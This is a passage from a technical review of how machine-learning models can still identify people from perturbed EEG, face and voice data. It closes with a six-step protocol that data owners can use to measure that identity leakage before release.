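Both studies used pictures of objects, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to identifying people. The mathematics of projection is the same, but early learning may differ because telling two people apart can require subtler features than telling a cat from a truck, and an EEG dataset may have only a few hundred trials per person. No published study appears to have fitted a new last layer to a network trained on protected EEG, or tracked such a network's identification accuracy on clean data during training. The near-chance accuracy reported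 by Chen and colleagues therefore measures only the networks' outputs, and their features may still contain information about identity.

### Identity in the covariance matrix

An attacker can also succeed by using a different summary of the recordings. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan reproduced the user-wise perturbation of Meng and colleagues, it pushed EEGNet below chance level but changed the accuracy of their five covariance classifiers by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The best stayed at 90.8% and another at 89.9%, while two simpler ones moved from 73.2% to 73.5% and from 77.3% to 77.2%.

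The covariance formula shows how this can happen. If *X* is a trial with *t* moments in time and Δ is the person's pattern, the covariance matrix of the perturbed trial is

(*X* + Δ)(*X* + Δ)ᵀ / *t* = *X X*ᵀ / *t* + (*X*Δᵀ + Δ*X*ᵀ) / *t* + ΔΔᵀ / *t*

The first term is the original covariance matrix. The second is close to zero on average, because the pattern is unrelated to the brain signal. The third is the same in every trial, so a classifier could use it as a clue, but it scales with the square of the pattern's size.

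If the pattern is 5% as large as the signal, the third term adds only 0.25% (0.05²) to the variance at each electrode. A four-second trial filtered to 8–30 Hz contains about 176 independent values per electrode (2 × 22 Hz × 4 s), so its measured variance fluctuates by about 11% (√(2/176)) from trial to trial by chance alone. A 0.25% shift is far too small to matter next to the real differences between people.

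EEGNet can detect the same pattern much more easily because it processes the recording itself, where the pattern always appears at the same moments. A network can multiply each value by the expected pattern and add up the products over time and across electrodes, so small contributions accumulate. With 22 independent electrodes, the total would shift by about three standard deviations (0.05 × √(22 × 176)). Real electrodes are correlated, so the figure would differ, but the pattern can be a strong clue for EEGNet while being almost undetectable in the covariance matrix.

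Muhaimin and Nagarajan don't say whether the covariance classifiers were tested on a clean session, but this hardly matters for these results because such a small pattern barely changes the covariance matrix. Filtering may weaken the pattern further, since Meng and colleagues designed theirs for 4 to 40 Hz and the covariance classifiers use only 8 to 30 Hz. Attackers have reason to apply this filter anyway, because it raised the best covariance classifier's accuracy on unprotected data from 85.1% to 90.8%.

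A larger pattern would be easier to detect. A square wave half as large as the signal raises the variance by about a quarter, well above the chance fluctuation. An owner could also concentrate a faint pattern in combinations of electrodes that naturally vary little, where it would cause a larger relative change in the covariance matrix. Neither approach has published results against covariance classifiers.

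### Identity in models trained for another task

The features of a task model can reveal identity too. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) calls this *overlearning*. They trained a network to predict gender from photos of 500 people, then trained a small second network to predict the person from the first network's features. The second network was correct for 33.65% of test photos, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the most common person. Gender alone can't explain this result, because knowing it rules out only about half of the candidates.

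Each person in that experiment had the same gender label in every photo. Another test used a model trained to predict the scores of online reviews, which vary within each person, as the labels in the movement recordings do. The model's features could be used to identify which of 137 people wrote a review 33.09% of the time, compared with 15.88% for guessing.

A likely reason is that different tasks require similar basic features. Song and Shmatikov found that the early layers of a gender network and an identity network became similar very early in training. A gender network trained on photos of 500 people also moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photos of 50 people. Song and Shmatikov suggest that more varied data lead to more general features, which would make large pooled datasets a greater concern.

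These features give an attacker an advantage. When Song and Shmatikov had identity labels for a set only 2 to 10% as large as the original, starting from the gender network raised accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points over training from scratch. Training the gender network to hide identity helped only partly. One method lowered identification from 33.65% to 30.23%. Another lowered it to 10.61%, but an attacker who first transformed the features could raise it to 16.40%.

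Newer tests have found the same problem in EEG. In *When Certificates Fail*, the model whose features identified people in a later session had learned to recognise emotions. Shuffling the identity labels in the training data reduced identification to chance level, so the result came from real differences between people. Removing 12 directions that separated the people lowered identification accuracy from 48% to about 30%, still far above chance, without harming emotion recognition. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) also cites a normally trained EEG model whose identification accuracy rose as training continued.

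A simple probe can miss identity that remains in the features. Lin and colleagues used linear classifiers to identify people from the features of three pretrained EEG models, with accuracies from 59% to 99.5%. They then removed every direction in the features that a linear classifier could use, and the linear classifiers' accuracy fell to chance or below. But for one model, a small neural network still identified the right person among 36 with 56.4% accuracy, where chance is 2.8%.

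An attacker can identify people whose data the model never trained on. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) trained a model on 288 people to estimate where someone is looking from simulated images of the eye. They gave an attacker 75 labelled images of each of 36 other people. The attacker identified these people 94.3% of the time from the model's features, and 72.6% of the time from only the three numbers that describe the gaze direction. Reducing the output to one of 128 broad directions lowered accuracy to 38.1%, still above the 2.8% expected by chance.

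Much of this may come from the recording conditions. All images of a person came from the same sequence, and six simple measurements of position and brightness identified people 95.5% of the time. Vimalkanth and Mitra's results therefore don't show how well the attack would work on another day. The EEG result from a later session is stronger evidence that task features contain lasting information about a person.

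General image models give a more reassuring result under a stricter test. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) examined four kinds of image encoder not trained for face recognition, including CLIP. They trained simple classifiers to compare the encoders' features for two photos, then tested them on new people, using a threshold intended to accept only about one in 10,000 pairs of different people as matches. The encoders revealed little about identity in this test, although CLIP revealed more than the others. The researchers work for an identity-verification company that may benefit from showing that such encoders are not biometric, but the strict threshold is reasonable for searching a large collection.

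Such a result can occur even when an attacker identifies 36 known people with high accuracy, because the attacker only has to choose the most likely one. It also applies only to frozen encoders, and an attacker can train the model further, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did when they turned CLIP into an accurate face recogniser.

### What labelled data the attacker needs

To name people from a task model's features, the attacker needs some labelled recordings or photos of them and a way to run the model on those. Song and Shmatikov point out that the labelled data need not come from the dataset the attacker is studying. Labelled EEG recordings, for example, could come from a headset linked to a named account.

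Suppose a laboratory releases perturbed movement recordings and a company trains a decoder on them. An attacker who has clean headset recordings labeled as Ana's or Ben's runs the recordings through the decoder and trains a small classifier on the resulting features. The classifier never receives perturbed data, so the perturbation can affect it only by changing what the decoder learned. That change is probably small, because Chen and colleagues' decoders still worked almost as well on clean recordings.

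Owners therefore can't rely on perturbing only the training data to protect against an attacker who has clean labelled data. However, no published study appears to have measured how well the attack works on a decoder trained with those patterns.

Identification fell sharply when Meng and colleagues tested an attacker whose only labelled recordings were the perturbed ones, though the later sessions used for testing may not have been clean. Apparently, the added patterns reached the decoder's features, and the identity classifier learned them instead of the brain signal.

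If each person's task label never changes, as with a diagnosis, the task model may learn the pattern too. That could hide identity better, but it would also make the model worse at its task.

An attacker with clean, named recordings could also train an identity classifier on them without the laboratory's data. The released decoder provides better features than the attacker could learn from a small collection. The gaze experiment suggests that Ana's recordings may contribute very little to those features, so perturbing them would hardly protect her from this attack.

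## How to measure identity leakage on clean inputs

The experiments so far suggest a six-step test that a data owner could run before releasing data. Researchers have used most of the steps in studies of EEG, faces or voices, but no published study combines all six, and some details appear to be untried.

### Step 1: Run all four combinations of clean and protected data

The owner trains the same kind of identity classifier twice, once on clean data and once on protected data, then tests each classifier on both kinds of data. Mehlman and Narayanan ran all four combinations for SAFE, their method of re-synthesising EEG. Chen and colleagues ran only the two with clean test data, which matter most for training-only protection.

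The table gives a suggested reading of the results, based on the theory and experiments covered so far. "High" and "low" refer to identification accuracy.

| Clean training, clean test | Protected training, clean test | Clean training, protected test | Protected training, protected test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Any | Any | The classifier is too weak to test the protection |
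| High | High | Any | Any | Training-only protection fails |
| High | Low | High | Any | Training on the release doesn't work, but someone with clean named recordings can identify people in it |
| High | Low | Low | High | The classifier recognises either the added patterns or identity information in an altered form |
| High | Low | Low | Low | None of the attackers tested succeeded, though a stronger one might |

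In the fourth case, the owner can find out what the classifier relies on by repeating the last test with newly drawn patterns. If accuracy falls to chance, the classifier was relying on the old patterns. The owner can also add Ana's pattern to Ben's clean recordings and count how often the classifier labels them as Ana's. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on pictures of objects, but no EEG version seems to have been published.

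The owner should also train a task model on the same data and test it on clean recordings, because some methods reduce identification mainly by making the training data unlike any ordinary recording.

### Step 2: Separate training and test data by day

If the owner randomly splits one recording session into training and test sets, that day's recording conditions help the classifier in the test, but they won't help an attacker trying to identify the same person a year later. This inflates the accuracy measured without protection, so the protection appears to remove more lasting identity information than it does.

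Chen and colleagues avoided random splits for this reason. For their two single-session datasets, however, they could separate only blocks of trials, which keeps neighbouring trials apart but still draws the training and test data from the same day.

The equivalent for photos would be to split them by date or event, because pictures from one party share lighting, clothes and often a camera. The main face studies didn't do this. Oh and colleagues put 80% of each person's photos in the training set and 20% in the test set, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used a 70/30 split.

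The owner also has to choose the perturbation and its size without looking at the test session. Muhaimin and Nagarajan did this by splitting the first session into two parts, one for fitting their Riemannian transform and one for comparing settings. Their strongest covariance attacker then identified 15.6% of trials in the second session. Using the second session to pick the best setting would have lowered this only to 15.0%. When they swapped the two sessions, the attacker identified 12.9%. Swapping sessions is easy and gives a rough idea of how much a result depends on the day.

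### Step 3: Specify what the attacker has

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions in voice anonymisation that began in 2020, offers a good model for this step. Users disguise their recordings before sharing them, and an attacker compares the disguised recordings with *enrolment* recordings, whose speakers are known. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) compares an unprotected baseline with three increasingly well-informed attackers:

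- An *ignorant* attacker doesn't know about the anonymisation and uses original enrolment recordings.
- A *lazy-informed* attacker also anonymises the enrolment recordings, so that they resemble the disguised ones, but uses a recogniser trained on ordinary speech.
- A *semi-informed* attacker anonymises the enrolment recordings and also trains the recogniser on anonymised speech.

The anonymiser picks a new target voice at random for each recording. Even the semi-informed attacker, who knows this procedure, doesn't know which voices were picked.

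The latest edition began in March 2026. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the semi-informed attacker a much better starting point. Part of the attacker's recogniser was pretrained on 94,000 hours of speech. The organisers then trained the whole recogniser on about 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech, in which software has replaced one speaker's voice with another's, and they adapt it to each anonymiser under test. They call this the strongest threat model considered to date.

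These grades don't transfer directly to training-only protection. In VoicePrivacy the attacker wants to identify people in the disguised recordings, but here the attacker learns from protected recordings and identifies people in clean ones. A suggested equivalent has four levels:

1. The attacker trains an ordinary classifier on the protected release and suspects nothing.
2. The attacker knows the method but not the patterns. They can filter or shift the recordings, subtract trials from each other, and practise on other people's data.
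3. The attacker also has a feature extractor pretrained on other people.
4. The attacker also has a few clean recordings, labelled with names, of people in the release.

Chen and colleagues tested the first level and part of the second on EEG. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested all four levels on faces, including a gallery with one clean photo of the user. Nobody appears to have tested the EEG patterns at the third or fourth level.

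The fourth level needs an extra control because an attacker with clean named recordings can identify people without the protected release. The owner should therefore run the same attack with and without the release. If accuracy is 60% without it and 62% with it, the release adds only two percentage points, although the people in it are still easy to identify.

### Step 4: Report the strongest of several attackers

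The result for an owner to report is the highest identification accuracy any attacker reaches. An average over attackers isn't much use, since a real attacker can try several methods and keep the best. VoicePrivacy likewise defines privacy as the lowest error rate among all attackers.

Measured leakage can depend substantially on the choice of attacker. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), 11 teams attacked seven anonymisation systems. The best attacks cut the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points compared with the organisers' attacker, so earlier evaluations had overestimated the protection. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) describes systems that fell from the category for error rates of at least 40% to the one starting at 20%. It attributes such inflated error rates to attackers that generalise poorly, not to strong anonymisation.

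For six of the seven systems, the winning attack started from a pretrained speaker recogniser and adapted it to the anonymised speech. This is a good reason to include a pretrained model in EEG tests too.

Testing against the strongest attack can also change which protection seems best. Chen and colleagues' error-minimising noise gave the lowest average identification accuracy, but on two of the three datasets with detailed results, the square wave did better against the strongest attack.

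The highest accuracy among the attackers tested is only a lower bound on leakage, as Muhaimin and Nagarajan point out about their own results. Their strongest covariance attacker reached 15.6% accuracy, but EEGNet reached 83.3% on the same protected recordings. Such a test shows the owner that an attacker can identify at least that share of trials, but it can't rule out that another attacker would identify more.

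Trying many attackers on a small test set can instead overstate leakage, because one of them may do well by luck. An attacker that guesses at random among nine people, once for each person, gets three or more right about 7% of the time. If ten such attackers guess independently, the best one gets at least three right about half the time, and the owner would then report at least 33% accuracy when there is no leakage.

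One remedy is to choose the attacker on a second session and measure its accuracy on a third. With only two sessions, the owner can shuffle the names in the test data many times, pick the best attacker each time, and see how often its accuracy is as high as with the real names. Muhaimin and Nagarajan fixed nearly all their attackers' settings in advance. For one attacker, they deliberately reported the most accurate of four settings on the test session, which can only make the protection look worse.

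### Step 5: Pool many recordings of each person

To pool a session's trials into one decision, Muhaimin and Nagarajan computed each trial's covariance matrix, averaged the matrices of several trials from the second session, and chose the person whose first-session average was closest. They repeated this with 20 random selections of trials. The table gives identification accuracy in percent when both sessions are unprotected and when both are protected by the Riemannian transform.

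| Trials pooled | 9 people, unprotected | 9 people, protected | 54 people, unprotected | 54 people, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3 | 3.9 | 82.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 97.2 | 2.2 | 87.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 96.7 | 1.1 | 89.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 90.3 | 0.5 |
| All | 100.0 | 0.0 | 90.7 | 1.9 |
| Chance level | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Without protection, averaging trials removes much of the variation between them and leaves what is typical of the person. With protection, the remaining variation is centred on the group average, so averaging more trials moves the result towards the group rather than any one person.

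The best way to pool trials depends on the data. On the nine-person dataset, a majority vote over single-trial decisions did slightly worse with fifty trials (88.9%) than with one (92.2%), because the classifier consistently misidentified one person. On the 54-person dataset, the majority vote reached 94.4% with all trials and beat averaging. The owner should therefore try several pooling rules. With protection, none of the four rules that Muhaimin and Nagarajan tried exceeded chance by more than two percentage points.

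That reassuring result applies only to covariance attackers. Muhaimin and Nagarajan don't report pooled decisions for EEGNet, but if EEGNet's errors were spread fairly evenly across people, a majority vote would identify almost everyone in the nine-person dataset.

The later session was also protected, so the result doesn't show what pooling would achieve on clean recordings. There seem to be no published EEG results on pooling clean recordings with a classifier trained on protected data. In the example with Ana and Ben, averaging 100 clean trials undid the protection completely, so an owner who reports only single-trial accuracy could miss most of the leakage.

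The risk of identifying people from anonymised voice recordings can grow quickly with the number of utterances available. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) tried to match anonymised recordings of 4,949 people with other recordings of the same people. With one utterance, they almost never found the right match for most speakers, but with five, they found it in every attempt for most speakers.

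### Step 6: Choose a metric that can reveal failure

**Accuracy on yes-or-no questions.** An attacker can ask whether a recording is of a specific person, such as Ana, rather than who is in it. Muhaimin and Nagarajan reproduced a published attack of this kind on the 54-person dataset, with training and test trials from the same session. After protection, the classifier was still right 98.16% of the time, which sounds like a serious leak.

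But it was right mainly because 53 of every 54 trials come from someone other than Ana. It wrongly accepted another person's trial at a rate of 0.0001 and wrongly rejected the right person's at a rate of 0.989. Its accuracy was therefore

(53/54) × (1 − 0.0001) + (1/54) × (1 − 0.989) = 0.9816

A program that always answers "no" would score 98.15%. The *half total error rate* avoids this problem by giving both kinds of error equal weight:

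(false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) / 2 = (0.0001 + 0.989) / 2 ≈ 0.49

The published value, from unrounded rates, is 0.494, and a classifier that always says "no" gets 0.5. Without protection, the rate was 0.049.

Identity information can remain even when the half total error rate is near 0.5. The classifier accepted 1.1% of the right person's trials but only 0.01% of other people's. If everyone contributes the same number of trials, about two thirds of its acceptances are correct. In a second version with 36 electrodes instead of 20, the half total error rate was 0.430, and about 87% of acceptances were correct. This might be useful to an attacker who can wait for a confident match.

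The half total error rate also depends on how similar two recordings must be for the classifier to accept them as a match. The owner should therefore vary that threshold and report both the equal error rate and the share of correct matches still accepted when false acceptances are very rare.

When the attacker chooses among known people, the owner should report the number of candidates with every accuracy figure, because chance accuracy depends on it. Muhaimin and Nagarajan trained one covariance network on 9, 18, 27 and 54 people from the same unprotected dataset, and its accuracy was 87.0%, 82.4%, 74.0% and 66.1%, respectively. Accuracy fell because the network had more people to choose from, not because the recordings had become more private.

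If some people have more trials than others, an attacker can score above 1/N, where N is the number of people, by always naming the person with the most trials. Balanced accuracy, which Chen and colleagues used, avoids this. Training with shuffled names is another good check, because if the classifier still scores above chance, something is wrong with the test.

**Accuracy below chance.** A result slightly below chance is usually random variation, but a large and stable shortfall can contain information. One covariance attacker scored 3.5% on the nine protected people, and 0.9% when the two sessions were swapped. An attacker can reverse consistent mix-ups, like the one between Ana and Ben, but can do little more than rule out the predicted name if the classifier's errors are spread evenly. To check for consistent mix-ups, the owner could use half of the clean test trials to learn which name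 the classifier gives each person, then correct the names accordingly in the other half and measure accuracy there.

A score of exactly 11.1% also needs checking. It can come from a classifier that gives every trial the same name, as some in Chen and colleagues' study probably did. But a classifier that always recognises one person and never the other eight could get the same score, and it would completely expose that person.

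When the attacker pools a whole session, each person is either identified or not, so with nine people accuracy moves in steps of 11.1 percentage points. The difference between 0.0% and 11.1% is one person, and Muhaimin and Nagarajan warn against drawing conclusions from it. Random guessing identifies nobody about 35% of the time. An attacker has to identify at least four of the nine (44%) before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, since random guessing does that well only about 1% of the time. With 54 people, four correct matches are also enough, but accuracy is then only 7.4%.

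A small test can't rule out substantial leakage. If an attacker identifies none of nine people, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar people the attacker could identify is 28%. With none of 54 identified, the limit is 5.4%. These limits assume that the people tested are a random sample, which laboratory volunteers rarely are.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan calculated confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, or repeatedly drawing a new group from the people tested, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average. For one covariance attacker, protection lowered accuracy by 79.7 percentage points on the nine-person dataset, with a 95% interval of 53.1 to 99.8. With 54 people, the reduction was 88.4 points, with a much narrower interval of 81.3 to 94.6. If everyone has the same result, every new group gives the same average and the bootstrap interval has zero width, so the upper limits of 28%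 and 5.4% are more informative.

These intervals are needed even when training is repeated. Chen and colleagues averaged five runs, and Oh and colleagues averaged three. Repeated runs show how much accuracy depends on randomness in training, but not how much it would change with different people.

The owner should also publish the individual results, without names, since an average can hide a few people who are always identified. But a person who is safe from one attacker may not be safe from another. Dufour and colleagues tested 18 combinations of attacker, anonymiser and amount of speech. Only five people were among the easiest to identify in all 18, while 4,300 of the 4,949 were among the easiest in at least one. *VoxAnon* (2026) covers 16 combinations of attacker and anonymiser for the same reason, counting unaltered speech as an anonymiser.

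### What the main studies tested

None of the main EEG and face studies carried out the whole procedure. The largest gap is that no study in the table combined pooling with clean test data.

| Step | Chen and colleagues, EEG | Muhaimin and Nagarajan, EEG | Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, faces | Oh and colleagues, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protected training, clean test | Yes | No, both protected | Yes | Yes |
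| 2. Separate days or sessions | Four of six datasets | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Best-equipped attacker | Processes data, adversarial training | Trains from scratch | Pretrained, adapted to the method | Trains from scratch |
| 4. Several attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Pooled inputs | No | Covariance attackers only | No | No |
| 6. Intervals across people | No | Yes | No, average of 20 people | No, average of three runs |
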